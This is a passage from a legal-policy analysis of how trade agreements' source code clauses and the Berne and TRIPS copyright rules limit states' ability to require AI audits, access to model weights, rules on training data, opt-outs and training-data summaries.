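The three studies are not fully independent, since Irion also co-wrote the 2024 brief. Their evidence that the clause has already harmed AI regulation is also thin. Jones and colleagues refer to "mounting evidence", but their main example is the drafting of the AI Act, where the change most clearly traceable to the clause had little practical effect.

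### The defenders' replies

Source code clauses date only from 2015, and few governments had tried to require AI audits before the AI Act, so whether the two can coexist has hardly been tested. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American trade group for technology companies, maintains that rules against consumer harm "can coexist with these trade rules" and have done so for decades (CCIA (2023)). That may be true of older digital trade rules.

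Defenders of source code clauses can argue first that regulators keep some access to code. USMCA expressly lets them see it for a specific investigation. The CPTPP has no such exception. Jones and colleagues consider this a serious defect, but the CPTPP may not need an exception because it bans only demands tied to market access. A regulator that suspects a company of fraud can probably order it to produce its code and fine it for refusing, but an order to produce the code or leave the market would breach the ban.

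The general exceptions offer a second way to justify audits. Irion replies that the state has to prove its case under the necessity test, which is risky while countries have no agreed standards for auditing AI. But she accepts that a law confined to high-risk systems, like the AI Act, has a better chance than a broader one. Jones and colleagues quote Mitchell, Let and Tang, who advise regulators to demand code only in exceptional situations, where a system poses a high risk to life, health, public morals or public order. A state could follow that advice and still inspect software that controls insulin pumps, but it would have trouble defending a rule that every developer must file its code with a ministry.

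Finally, many audits don't require source code. Irion herself says so, and none of the simulated auditors that Goyal and colleagues trained read any. This reply depends on the assumption that the clause does not restrict audits that don't use code.

### Five kinds of audit

The table shows whether the source code clause in each of three agreements would forbid a state from requiring an audit before a company can sell a model. "Barred" means the state would have to rely on the general or security exceptions to require the audit.

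| What the auditor examines | CPTPP | USMCA | EU–UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers to queries | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Documentation | Allowed | Allowed, but unclear for descriptions of algorithms | Allowed |
| Source code | Barred for mass-market software, except for critical infrastructure | Probably barred as a routine check; allowed for a specific investigation | Barred, unless a listed exception applies, such as public safety online |
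| Model weights | Probably allowed | Unclear, but probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Training data | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Someone who queries a model through an API does not see the API's source code, though Irion is right that programmers write APIs in source code. If sending a query counted as access to source code, everyone who pays for a chatbot would already have such access. The clause would matter if a law demanded the code of the API itself. A state might also require a developer to build a special interface for auditors. The developer would then have to write new code but would not have to show it to anyone, and the CPTPP expressly lets states require changes to software that are necessary to comply with the law.

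Jones and colleagues think a tribunal might still include APIs, so they want future agreements to exclude them expressly. That would be an easy way to remove the doubt, but the existing texts already favour the auditor.

Documentation of a model's intended uses, test results and known faults contains no source code unless the developer includes some. But USMCA also protects "an algorithm expressed in that source code", which a developer might invoke against a demand to describe its method. A footnote in the UK–Ukraine agreement addresses this by including algorithms embedded in source code but excluding the same algorithm in any other form, "including in prose". A developer could argue that the UK and Ukraine needed the footnote because "algorithm" would otherwise cover prose. A regulator could answer that they were only clarifying what "embedded" already meant. The regulator has the better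 argument under USMCA too, because "expressed in that source code" seems to describe the form in which the treaty protects the algorithm. Irion likewise thinks that "source code" does not cover the concept of an algorithm before anyone turns it into code.

The clause was written to prevent audits of source code, and the three agreements differ most on these audits. Under the CPTPP, a chatbot with millions of users is presumably mass-market software, while a model built for a single bank is not. A general-purpose model is harder to classify if an electricity company also uses it to run the grid. The agreement does not say whether such a model loses its protection everywhere or only where it runs the grid.

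Under USMCA, a government could argue that each check before release is a "specific" inspection because it concerns one model from one developer. The words "inspection" and "examination" support this argument, since officials inspect restaurants and lifts without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing. But the word "specific" would have almost no effect if the exception covered every model as a matter of course, so USMCA probably bars routine checks.

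The EU–UK agreement's exception for public safety online might cover a chatbot that tells users how to make explosives. For most other systems, a state would need to rely on the general exceptions.

Training data is not source code, though Jones and colleagues think the term might reasonably include it. The small lender's 10,000 loan records do not instruct a computer to do anything, and neither do the novels and photographs used to train a large model. But the scripts that a developer writes to collect and filter its data are source code, so the clause would apply to an auditor who wanted to check the filtering directly. EU trade officials evidently distinguished data from code in 2021, since they had "full" access removed from the draft AI Act only for code. Developers who want to keep their data secret have to rely on trade secret law.

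### Are model weights source code?

None of the three agreements mentions model weights. Whether the source code clause covers them matters more for AI than any other question about the clause, because weights determine what a model does and auditors increasingly want to examine them.

A developer could argue that a source code clause also covers model weights. Jones and colleagues report that "code" often refers to machine learning models, since a computer can execute them as instructions. It would not matter that no human wrote the weights, because, as Irion points out, programs can generate source code too. The developer could also argue that, since the clause is meant to stop governments from extracting foreign companies' technology, it would be odd to protect training code but not the more valuable weights. Someone who stole the weights of a leading model could run it the same day, but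 with only the training code they would still need the data and a great deal of computing power.

The regulator could answer with the dictionary definition of source code that Irion uses, "a program in a source language". People can read a source language, such as Python or C, but a computer has to translate it before it can follow the instructions. Weights are not written in a source language. A program loads them as data, much as a calculator takes the numbers someone types into it.

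The clause's omission of object code also supports the regulator's argument that weights are not covered. Object code, the machine-readable version of a program, contains the whole working program, yet the clause protects only source code. TRIPS names both, so the negotiators knew the difference. Weights are more like object code, because a computer produces both and people can hardly read either. Negotiators who left out object code are unlikely to have included weights without saying so.

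The developer can reply that negotiators had no reason to protect object code, because software companies give it to every customer who installs their program, whereas the developer of a closed model gives its weights to nobody. This is a good argument for adding weights to future agreements but a weaker one for reading them into existing ones, because a tribunal can use a treaty's purpose to choose between plausible meanings of a term, but not to add a new meaning.

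EU law also distinguishes source code from parameters. The AI Act has separate rules on access to each, and the Commission's regulation of July 2026 lists source code and weights separately. This is some evidence of how regulators ordinarily use the words, though one party's later legislation can't settle what a treaty means.

USMCA is a closer case because it also protects algorithms, which it defines as sequences of steps. The small lender's two weights, 0.8 and −1.5, are not steps themselves, but the rule that uses them is a sequence of steps: multiply the income by 0.8, multiply the debts by 1.5, subtract the second result from the first, and lend if the answer is above zero. A regulator who knows the general method and obtains the weights therefore has the complete algorithm.

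The developer must still show that its source code expresses this algorithm. If the program reads the weights from a separate file, the code only multiplies each figure by whatever number the file contains. If the programmer typed 0.8 and −1.5 into the code, the code expresses the full rule, and USMCA protects that rule. Large models keep their billions of weights in separate files, so a demand for those files probably falls outside USMCA. The point remains unclear because a panel might dislike a distinction that depends on where a developer stores its numbers.

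To run the weights, Norland's laboratory would need a program that arranges them in layers and calculates the model's answers. If Norland demanded the program's source code before release, the clause would apply again. Norland could instead accept object code, as long as the program let the laboratory read the model's activations and retrain the model, or it could write its own program from the developer's description of the model. A testing law that requires "the model and everything needed to run it" would be easier to challenge than one that requires weights and a working program.

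### Whose software the clause protects

Each clause covers only software owned by a person of another party to the agreement. A "person" is a citizen or a company, and a company normally belongs to the country under whose law it was incorporated. The EU–UK agreement also requires a company to have substantive business operations in that country.

Protection therefore depends on where a developer is based and where it sells. At the end of 2024, an American developer could benefit from a source code clause in Canada, Mexico and Japan, but not in the EU, the UK or Australia. A French developer had protection in the UK and Japan. A British one had it in the EU and most CPTPP countries, but not yet in Canada or Mexico, which had not ratified the UK's accession. A Chinese developer had none under any of these agreements. If the UK had required all four to file their source code before selling a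 model, only the French developer's software would have been covered. The American and Chinese companies, which make most of the leading models, would have had to look to other treaties for protection.

The clause also doesn't protect developers from their own government. USMCA does not stop the United States, or a state such as California, from inspecting an American company's code.

Within a corporate group, protection depends on which company owns the software. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London but an American parent company. Article 207 of the EU–UK agreement would protect a model's code in the EU if a British company in the group owned it, but not if the American parent owned it and licensed it to the British company. Outsiders seldom know which company in a group owns the code, and a regulator might find out only when the developer objected.

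A corporate group could also move its software to gain protection. An American developer might transfer its code to a subsidiary in Singapore, a CPTPP member, before offering a model in Australia. The CPTPP's clause has no rule about when the owner must have acquired the software. But only Singapore could start a dispute with Australia, and it might see little reason to do so for an American company.

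### The Waitangi Tribunal's inquiry, 2021

New Zealand's Waitangi Tribunal held a public inquiry into whether the CPTPP's digital rules would make the government afraid to regulate. The Tribunal is a standing commission that investigates claims that the Crown, meaning the New Zealand government, has broken the Treaty of Waitangi, which the Crown signed with Māori chiefs in 1840. A group of Māori claimants challenged the Trans-Pacific Partnership in 2016. Mediation settled their complaints about secrecy and consultation, and by the last hearings, in November 2020, only the electronic commerce chapter was in dispute.

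The claimants wanted Māori to have control over data about them and over mātauranga Māori, the body of Māori knowledge and culture. According to Jones and colleagues, the concern about source code was that algorithms could have biased assumptions in their design and training data. The claimants asked the tribunal to recommend suspending further negotiations on electronic commerce until New Zealand had designed a proper system of protection. The Crown relied on the agreement's exceptions, including one for measures New Zealand takes to fulfil the Treaty of Waitangi.

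The Waitangi Tribunal (2021) sided with the claimants on the main question. In its summary, it called the risks to Māori interests significant and found that relying on exceptions fell short of the Crown's duty of "active protection". It faulted the government for basing its negotiating position on existing policy, and considered mātauranga Māori too central to Māori identity for the Crown alone to weigh it against other trade objectives.

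New Zealand's foreign ministry described the tribunal's findings to its minister in a briefing, *Wai 2522 E-commerce Report* (MFAT, 2022). The tribunal had concluded that there was "a material risk of regulatory chill", but acknowledged that it was hard to quantify the risks or tell whether they would lead to actual harm. It reached its conclusion by considering three articles together, on moving data across borders, storing data locally and source code, so it is unclear how much risk it attributed to the source code clause.

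The finding also concerns New Zealand's duties to Māori rather than what the CPTPP permits. Under a duty of active protection, the Crown can be at fault for accepting a serious risk, even if the CPTPP's exceptions would have protected a particular law. A trade panel would have to decide whether they protected that law.

The tribunal made no recommendations, which the ministry called a notable departure from normal practice. The tribunal explained that the government had already changed its approach, for example by supporting new Māori bodies that advise on trade policy. It refused to call for negotiations to be suspended, but agreed with an earlier advisory board that New Zealand should review its digital trade policy and avoid fixed positions in the meantime.

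In September 2022 officials proposed that the government continue this work, write to the claimants and report to ministers again in 18 months, without a public announcement. They argued that the risk of regulatory chill had not materialised, and listed the government's many projects with Māori on data and digital policy. These projects show that the CPTPP had not stopped policymaking, but officials could still have quietly dropped some ideas because of it. The ministry itself was preparing a letter to other departments about New Zealand's trade commitments, in order to prevent "overly cautious policy development or 'regulatory chill'". Such a letter is a sensible precaution if officials tend to overestimate what a treaty forbids.

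The inquiry's effect on later agreements is uncertain. Jones and colleagues write that New Zealand stopped negotiating source code provisions after the tribunal's finding, and cite its agreement with the UK as an example. But the two countries had announced an agreement in principle before the tribunal reported, and the ministry instead credits the report with an early review of the digital chapter. New Zealand's agreement with the EU, signed in 2023, includes a source code clause, which Jones and colleagues cite elsewhere in their brief. That agreement also has new wording on the government's ability to protect Māori rights in digital trade.

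The CPTPP's source code clause has not changed. New Zealand officials promised to look for chances to revisit the digital rules, and Jones and colleagues urged the UK to use the agreement's general review to renegotiate the clause. The review ended in November 2025. The recommendations in the UK government's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) General Review Report* (2025) call for negotiations on electronic commerce, including new provisions on AI and better rules on data flows, cybersecurity and consumer protection. They do not mention source code. Officials are due to report on progress by the end of 2026.

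### The American withdrawal and the WTO text, 2023 and 2024

In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for a source code clause it had proposed in the WTO's negotiations on electronic commerce, which about 90 members had joined. It also withdrew support for proposals on data flows and on requirements to store data locally. USTR (2023) explained that many countries were re-examining their approaches to data and source code, and that the United States wanted to leave "enough policy space for those debates to unfold". The American Action Forum, a think tank that opposed the decision, quotes USTR as also citing the need to deal with anticompetitive behaviour in the digital economy. Third World Network published an article welcoming the change as consistent with the administration's domestic technology policy.

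Business groups reacted angrily. Murphy (2023), then head of international affairs at the US Chamber of Commerce, predicted that the effects on American companies and their workers would be "swift and painful". CCIA warned that other countries would fill the gap with protectionist or authoritarian rules. Leading members of Congress also objected, according to the law firm Wiley's *USTR Reverses Course on WTO Digital Trade Talks* (2023). CSIS's *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows* adds that Congress had approved these objectives by 385 votes to 41 in the House and 89 to 10 in the Senate, the votes on USMCA.

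The objection about American companies is partly right, because the clause would have protected them in many countries that have no such agreement with the United States. But China, whose demands for source code were the main reason for the clause, opposed it in the same negotiations and was unlikely to accept it.

USTR's reason is not entirely convincing either. A WTO source code clause would have limited what American regulators could demand from foreign developers, but it would have left them free to inspect the code of American developers, which make most of the models Americans use. The withdrawal also left the clauses in USMCA and the agreement with Japan in force. USTR did not name any American law or bill that the clause would have prevented. Its statement is evidence that a government thought the risk worth avoiding, but not of how large the risk was.

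Australia, Japan and Singapore, which led the negotiations, published a final text in July 2024. It has rules on matters such as electronic signatures, spam and customs duties, but no source code clause, so it would not restrict AI audits through one. The United States did not endorse the text, partly because it considered the security exception inadequate. Adding the agreement to the WTO's rules requires every member's consent, which its supporters had not obtained by the end of 2025. India was among the members opposed. Source code clauses have continued to spread through bilateral and regional agreements, and Jones and colleagues found in 2024 that the EU, the UK, Japan, Australia and Singapore were still including them.

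## Training data and the copyright treaties, 2018 to 2026

Source code clauses have little effect on training data, so it is mainly the copyright treaties that limit a state's freedom to decide which works developers may copy. The Berne Convention and TRIPS allow copying without the author's consent only under exceptions that pass the three-step test. Since 2018 states have adopted or proposed very different rules for AI training, and no WTO panel has ruled on any of them.

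### Five kinds of training rule

| Rule | Where | May a company train without consent? | Must it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad exception | Japan, Singapore | Yes | No |
| Fair use | United States | Depends on the case | Not if the use is fair |
| Exception with opt-out | EU | Yes, unless the right holder has reserved the work | No |
| Compulsory licence | India (proposal) | Yes | Yes |
| No exception for commercial training | UK | No | As the licence provides |

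Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, which dates from 2018, lets anyone use a work for a purpose other than enjoying the thoughts or feelings it expresses, such as analysing a novel's sentences with a computer program. The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner, for instance if a developer copies a database that the owner sells for computer analysis. Section 244 of Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 lets developers, including companies, copy a work for computational data analysis if they have lawful access to it. Neither country lets authors opt their works out of these exceptions.

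American law has no exception written for AI. Judges decide whether a use is fair by weighing factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market for the work, and in 2025 they reached different results. One judge ruled against a company that had copied a legal publisher's material to build a competing research tool. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup held that training on books was fair but keeping a library of pirated ones was not, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had brought too little evidence of harm, but he thought that unlicensed training would be illegal in most cases.

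The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining (the automated analysis of text and data). Article 3 covers scientific research by research organisations and cultural institutions. Article 4 covers anyone with lawful access, for any purpose, unless the right holder has reserved the right to mine the work. In 2024 a Hamburg court applied the research exception to LAION, a non-profit that had copied a photograph while building a dataset for training image generators. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics from their training data, and that the exceptions did not cover those copies.

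The EU's Court of Justice has yet to rule in its first case on generative AI, in which Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, accuses Google of reusing its articles in the Gemini chatbot. Advocate General Szpunar, whose advice does not bind the court, advised on 3 November that the questions about training were hypothetical and inadmissible (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). The court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), gives two reasons. Nothing showed that Google had trained on these articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publisher's right covers. Szpunar discussed training anyway, in partly provisional terms. He considered that it involves reproduction and that the three-step test "does not call for a different interpretation" of the EU's exception. If the court follows his advice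 on admissibility, its judgment will leave both points open.

In December 2025 a committee convened by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a compulsory licence. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and authors could not refuse. A central body would collect royalties at rates set by a government-appointed committee. India would have to amend its Copyright Act to adopt the proposal.

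The UK's 2014 exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research. According to Rosati (2025), in *Copyright Exceptions and Fair Use Defences for AI Training*, the government planned in 2022 to extend it to every purpose but abandoned the plan in 2023. In December 2024 the government consulted on an exception with an opt-out, much like the EU's. It shelved that plan in March 2026, after 11,520 mostly unenthusiastic responses, according to the Wolters Kluwer blog post *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room*. The same post reports that the European Parliament has urged the Commission to revise EU copyright law for generative AI. Australia ruled out an exception for text and data mining in October 2025.

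### Is training a use of works "as works"?

The three-step test applies only to exceptions from rights that the treaties guarantee. If copying for training is not "reproduction" in Berne's sense, a state may allow it on any terms. Senftleben takes this position in *Copyright Data Improvement for AI Licensing*. On his view, the fear of breaching the treaties is largely misplaced, and the EU gives authors more protection than the treaties require.

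The argument starts from Article 9(1) of the Berne Convention, which covers reproduction "in any manner or form" without defining it. In 1996, governments negotiating a new WIPO treaty considered a draft article confirming that reproduction includes temporary copies, such as those a computer makes to display a web page. They deleted it after Singapore, the Nordic countries, the African Group and others objected, several of them on the ground that such copies were not reproductions at all. Supporters of the argument infer that states kept the freedom to decide about each new kind of copying as it appeared, although nobody at the conference discussed text and data mining. They also argue that AI developers use works as data and not "as a work", because a training copy is made for a program to analyse rather than for someone to read, as a photocopy is. Japan's exception rests on a similar idea.

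The delegates in 1996 were arguing about copies that last for moments, but a developer may keep millions of books on its servers for months. The conference also adopted a statement that storing a work digitally in an electronic medium is reproduction. The vote was 51 to 5 with 30 abstentions, which weakens the statement's authority, but its wording fits a training set fairly well. WIPO's guide to the Berne Convention also reads the reproduction right broadly.

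The argument is also stronger for research than for chatbots. A historian who mines old newspapers to find out when a word came into use gets only a date, whereas a language model learns to write prose and occasionally reproduces passages from the books it was trained on. This makes it harder to maintain that the developer had no interest in how the authors expressed themselves. Rosati goes further in an October 2025 post on The IPKat blog, *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test)*, and finds no remaining doubt that training engages copyright. Szpunar's opinion supports her on EU law but is weaker evidence about Berne, because the EU directive he was interpreting expressly includes temporary copies and Berne does not.

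A cautious government should therefore assume that the test applies. Japan and Singapore face the greatest risk if Senftleben is wrong, because their exceptions provide no payment to authors and no way for them to opt out.

### The three steps applied to training

Suppose that Norland dropped its payment duty and let any developer copy any published work for training, free of charge.

Norland's exception is clearly defined, as the first step requires. Whether it is also narrow depends on what one counts. *An Exceptional Formality Under Berne* (Bersh 2024), a student article, applies the WTO panel's method in the American bars case to Article 4 of the EU directive. Bersh puts Article 4's coverage at 100% because it is open to every company that mines text and data. That is well above the share of bars and restaurants that the panel found too broad. She argues that the opt-out does not lower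 the figure, because every developer still benefits as long as one right holder has not opted out.

Almost any exception would fail under this calculation. An exception for charities that copy books into Braille, for example, would also cover 100% of those charities. The panel's denominator was all bars, restaurants and shops, including those that never played music. A comparable figure for training might be AI developers' share of all businesses that copy works, which is small. A better reason to doubt that Norland's exception is narrow is the number of works it covers, which includes nearly everything on the internet. An exception for research institutes would be much safer.

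Norland's exception probably fails the second step if selling training licences is now a normal way to earn money from a work. Rosati lists OpenAI's deals with publishers such as Axel Springer and the Financial Times, music generators trained under licence, and collective licences from bodies in the United States, Britain and Sweden. The Wolters Kluwer post also cites the Anthropic settlement as a price for training, but this is poor evidence because Anthropic paid to settle claims over pirated copies, after the judge had found the training itself lawful.

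Pointing to licences as evidence of a market is somewhat circular, because companies buy them partly out of fear that the law requires it. A country that had always allowed free training would have few. Under the bars ruling, a state cannot rely on that lack of licences, but not every use an owner could charge for counts as normal exploitation. By 2026 publishers of news and music plainly have a market for training licences, while the owner of a personal website with holiday photographs hardly does. Norland could improve its position by excluding works that right holders already offer for training, much as Japan excludes databases sold for analysis. Bersh thinks that even the EU's exception might pass the second step, because an owner who wants to sell licences can opt out.

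The Wolters Kluwer post makes a newer argument, often called market dilution, about what models produce. If readers ask a chatbot for a light romance instead of buying a novel, romance novelists sell fewer books, even though the chatbot's story copies nobody's sentences. The post treats this as a conflict with normal exploitation if the outputs serve the same purpose as the originals, users find them interchangeable, and demand for human work in that part of the market falls or foreseeably will. It takes the idea partly from Judge Chhabria, who wrote that "indirect substitution is still substitution". *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* also considers such substitutes relevant to the three-step test.

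Copyright does not normally protect authors from competition by new works. If a writing school's graduates published so many romances that other novelists lost sales, those novelists could not sue the school. Judge Alsup compared training a model with teaching children to write. Judge Chhabria found the comparison inapt because one person with a model can produce far more competing works than a class of pupils could. A WTO panel would face a more technical difficulty. The panel in the bars case assessed each right separately, and a story that copies nothing does not compete with anyone's sale of copies in the way that free radio music competed with licensed music. Authors can reply that the story exists only because of the copies made in training. The post acknowledges that lawyers dispute whether outputs should count at all in judging an exception for training. It also offers little evidence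 of lost sales. Its main example, Amazon's restriction of self-publishing on Kindle after a surge in AI-generated books, shows only that supply increased.

The post does not conclude that all training breaches the treaties. It would leave free both non-commercial research and training with verifiable safeguards against outputs that replace the originals. Most commercial training would require a levy. Developers would need consent to use works created specially for training, or to build models whose outputs barely alter the originals and compete with them on a large scale. The post argues that the EU's rules as a whole fall short of this, and that American fair use is better placed because judges can consider market harm case by case.

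If Norland's exception passed the second step, it would still fail the third if it harmed right holders unreasonably. The bars panel looked at lost income, but Rosati argues that control also matters, because copyright is a right to prevent uses, not just to be paid for them. She also doubts that authors who can only claim payment would have the bargaining power to negotiate a proper rate. An opt-out would help Norland meet the third step, since the exception does less harm to authors who can withdraw their work.

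Bersh reports that 24 American artists' groups, which cannot bring WTO cases themselves, asked their government in July 2023 to use "all available means" to bring the EU into line with Berne. Doing so would invite scrutiny of US law, and the government would have to explain why unpaid training under fair use complied with Berne if the EU's exception did not.

### Does an opt-out breach the ban on formalities?

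A website owner in the EU typically opts out through robots.txt, a file listing the pages automated crawlers should not visit. Rosati notes that courts in Amsterdam and Hungary suggested this was an appropriate method. The Hamburg court that decided the LAION case thought an ordinary sentence in the site's terms could also be enough, because crawlers can now interpret it.

Under the EU exception, developers with lawful access to a work may copy it for training unless its author opts out. Bersh concludes that this makes protection depend on a declaration, a formality that Article 5(2) of the Berne Convention forbids. The Wolters Kluwer post reaches the same conclusion and adds that an opt-out comes too late for works already in a training set. It also cites a report by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, that the AI company Perplexity used undeclared crawlers to get around robots.txt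 files. That would put Perplexity outside the exception, but it doesn't affect whether the opt-out is a formality.

Vyas and Badwal argue in a two-part blog post that the opt-out is compatible with Article 5(2) of the Berne Convention, which bans formalities but leaves "the extent of protection" to the law of the country where the author claims it. In their view, an opt-out affects only that extent. They rely on two German statements from the negotiations. In 1884 a German delegate explained that formalities were what an author must do for the right to come into being, and the conference agreed. In 1908 Germany distinguished these external obligations from conditions that form part of the protection itself and that states may keep.

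But the 1908 statement weakens their case. Among its examples of external obligations that authors must be free from are "the express prohibition of reproduction and the reservation of rights". Germany meant notices printed at the head of a work, but a machine-readable notice reserving a work from text and data mining is a close modern equivalent.

Ginsburg reads the sentence about the extent of protection differently. In her view, a state may decide how far protection extends but may not make it depend on a formality, whether the formality applies when the right arises or when an exception takes effect. She also rejects Berne's old rule on newspaper articles as a model. When states adopted it, many people doubted that copyright covered anything in a newspaper, so a publisher who reserved its rights gained protection it would otherwise have lacked. Vyas and Badwal accept that this rule is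 a special case, but Senftleben treats it as proof that opt-outs are compatible with Berne.

Ginsburg argues that an opt-out can never make an exception permissible if the Berne Convention would otherwise prohibit it. Vyas and Badwal agree, and note that Turkey failed to join the convention in 1931 because its law required authors to deposit their works to keep control over translations.

The question is harder when the exception would pass the three-step test even without an opt-out. The opt-out then seems to give authors more than the minimum protection. Ginsburg doubts that a state may attach conditions to this extra protection, because Article 5(2) also covers rights that exceed the minimum. Her reading follows the text, but it would let the EU cure the breach by abolishing the opt-out and keeping the exception, which would leave authors worse off. A panel would probably look for a way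 to avoid that result, so in practice the opt-out's legality is likely to depend on whether free training passes the three-step test without it.

Opt-outs also fail in practice because a robots.txt file protects only the site it is on. SACEM, a French collecting society for music, has announced an opt-out on behalf of its members, but their lyrics appear on thousands of websites it does not control. A central register might fix this. Senftleben proposes that right holders send their opt-outs in a standard format to the EU's intellectual property office, with details of each work and its owner. A developer could then check one database and find out whom to pay for a licence.

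Such a register would remove much of the burden that makes the opt-out objectionable. Ginsburg has argued that authors should have to make any reservation only once, not in each country. An EU register would come closer to this, though Japan or Brazil could still require its own. But it would look more like the formalities that Berne abolished in 1908, especially if the EU recognised no other way to opt out. Senftleben relies on a distinction by the scholar Stef van Gompel, under which a state may regulate how authors exercise copyright as long as those who fail to comply do not completely lose the ability to exercise it. A novelist missing from a compulsory register could still sue a pirate publisher, but she could not stop anyone from training on her book. If Berne covers training, she would seem to have lost her right over that use. A voluntary register alongside other ways to opt out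 would be much easier to defend.

### Does payment rescue an exception?

India's proposal and Norland's law both replace the author's right to refuse with a right to be paid. Payment can remedy unreasonable harm but not a conflict with normal exploitation, so a licence of this kind is most vulnerable to challenge where authors already have a market.

Under India's proposal, a newspaper that sells its archive to developers for $5 million a year would have to accept whatever the official rate paid. The same licence would create new income for a poet whom no developer would have approached. India could argue that individual licensing is not how most works would normally earn money from training, because nobody can negotiate with millions of authors one by one. That defence is reasonable for most works in a training set but weak for large catalogues, which are often the most valuable part. Limiting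 the licence to works without an existing licensing offer would avoid the worst of the problem. Berne's appendix for developing countries would not help India, since its compulsory licences are for translations and for reprints used in teaching.

Most of the works in a large training set are foreign, so a state that makes developers pay for training may want to reserve the payments for its own nationals. Berne's national treatment rule forbids this if the payment is a copyright royalty, because the rule covers rights that a country "may hereafter grant" to its nationals. Ginsburg reads national treatment as the default, with reciprocity allowed only where the convention provides for it, as it does for the length of protection. The convention does not provide for reciprocity in payments for AI training.

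One of two partial ways around this is for Norland to tax AI companies and spend the money on grants to local writers. A grant that does not depend on the use of anyone's work is cultural policy rather than copyright. Several countries already pay authors for library loans and favour works in the national language, on the theory that the payment lies outside copyright. But the more closely Norland's grants tracked whose works the developers had used, the more they would resemble a royalty.

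The other way concerns performers, record producers and broadcasters, who are not authors in Berne's sense. Article 3.1 of TRIPS requires national treatment for them only for the rights that TRIPS itself provides. If Norland created a new payment for training on recordings, TRIPS would let it pay only its own singers and record companies. It would still have to pay foreign songwriters on the same terms as Norland's songwriters.

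### Consent, payment and deletion

The treaties leave states much freer to be strict with developers. A state can refuse to create a copyright exception for training, which leaves developers to obtain consent. The UK, for example, has no exception for commercial training. A state can also require payment on top of consent, for example by giving authors a share of licence fees that they cannot sign away to a publisher.

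A state may also let courts order a developer to delete a training set or even a model. Article 46 of TRIPS requires states to give courts the power to dispose of infringing goods, and of materials and tools used mainly to make them, taking proportionality into account. A library of pirated books clearly qualifies. Whether a model does depends on what it contains. In the Munich court's view, a model that has memorised lyrics contains copies of them. In November 2025 the High Court in London decided that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the photographs it was trained on. Bersh warns that deletion can be grossly disproportionate if only some of the training data was unlawful. If a court ordered the destruction of a foreign developer's $100 million model because it infringed the copyright in one novel, the developer would also have better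 grounds for an investment claim than most AI rules would give it.

### Training done abroad

Copyright is territorial, which gives developers a reason to train in countries with permissive rules. In the Stable Diffusion case, the picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim about training before judgment because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for respecting copyright holders' opt-outs. According to recital 106, in the Act's explanatory preamble, the duty applies wherever the training took place, so that no provider gains an advantage in the EU by following lower copyright standards elsewhere.

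Quintais (2025), in *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act*, doubts that a recital in the Act can extend the duty to have a copyright policy to training done outside the EU. A recital can explain an article but cannot create a duty that the article lacks. The article refers to EU copyright law, and whether a copy infringes ordinarily depends on the law of the country where it was made. A developer that copied novels in Japan, as Japanese law permits, has not infringed EU copyright, even if it later offers the finished model in France. Quintais argues that it would be odd to punish a company for lacking a policy to obey a law that never applied to it.

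Others defend the duty's wider reach. Quintais cites Stieper and Denga, who treat it like a product safety rule. A toy maker that wants to sell in the EU must meet EU standards wherever its factory is, and the same can apply to a model. Rosati argues that copying for training is an essential part of a single process that ends with a model on the EU market. Quintais answers that EU copyright law treats making a copy and making a model available as separate acts. He accepts that EU law applies if part of the training process has a clear link to EU territory, as web scraping may, and he prefers voluntary commitments under the Act's code of practice. Neither the duty nor the code covers an organisation such as LAION that assembles a dataset but offers no model of its own.

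The copyright treaties do not clearly prohibit the wider rule. Article 5(2) of Berne leaves the extent of protection to the country where the author claims it. This supports Quintais's view of what counts as infringement, but it does not prevent a country from setting conditions for selling a product. Japan might invoke the 2025 arbitration award against China, under which a WTO member may not frustrate other members' systems of protection and enforcement. But the award protected right holders' ability to enforce their patents, whereas Japan would be defending an exception that limits authors' rights.

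Trade rules are a more promising basis for a complaint. Norland's payment duty covers every developer that offers a model there, including one that trained in Singapore without paying. The complaining government would first have to show a breach, which is difficult when the same duty applies to everyone. If it succeeded, Norland might invoke Article XX(d) of the GATT, which excuses measures necessary to secure compliance with certain laws, including copyright law. That exception covers only goods, and it would help only if Norland's copyright law applied to training abroad, because otherwise the developer in Singapore would already have complied with it.

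## Publishing what a model was trained on, 2023 to 2026

Until recently, some developers published their training sources voluntarily. When OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3 in 2020, it named a filtered version of Common Crawl (a huge public collection of web pages), a smaller set of web pages, two sets of books and the English Wikipedia. For GPT-4, in 2023, it said only that it had used publicly available and licensed data. According to Buick (2025), in *Copyright and AI training data*, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the change by saying that more detail would help rivals copy the model and help careless or malicious people build their own. Many observers suspect that developers withhold this information mainly because they fear copyright claims.

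The EU and California now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. Developers cannot base an objection on copyright treaties, because disclosure helps authors, so they rely on trade secret protection.

### What the EU requires

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, and to give information to authorities and to companies that build on their models. In June 2023 the European Parliament had proposed a summary of copyrighted training data only. Critics called this unworkable, because a training set contains a vast number of works and copyright arises automatically in most of them. The adopted summary requirement covers all training content, whether or not copyright protects it, and has applied to new models since August 2025.

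The European Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. The detail it requires depends on where the data came from:

- **Public datasets:** the developer must name the large ones, meaning those that make up more than 3% of the public datasets it used for that type of content, such as text or images.
- **Scraped websites:** it must describe its crawlers and the period of collection, and list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Small companies may list fewer.
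- **Licensed data:** it must say whether it has licences and for what type of content, but need not name the licensors.
- **Data from users:** a general description is enough.
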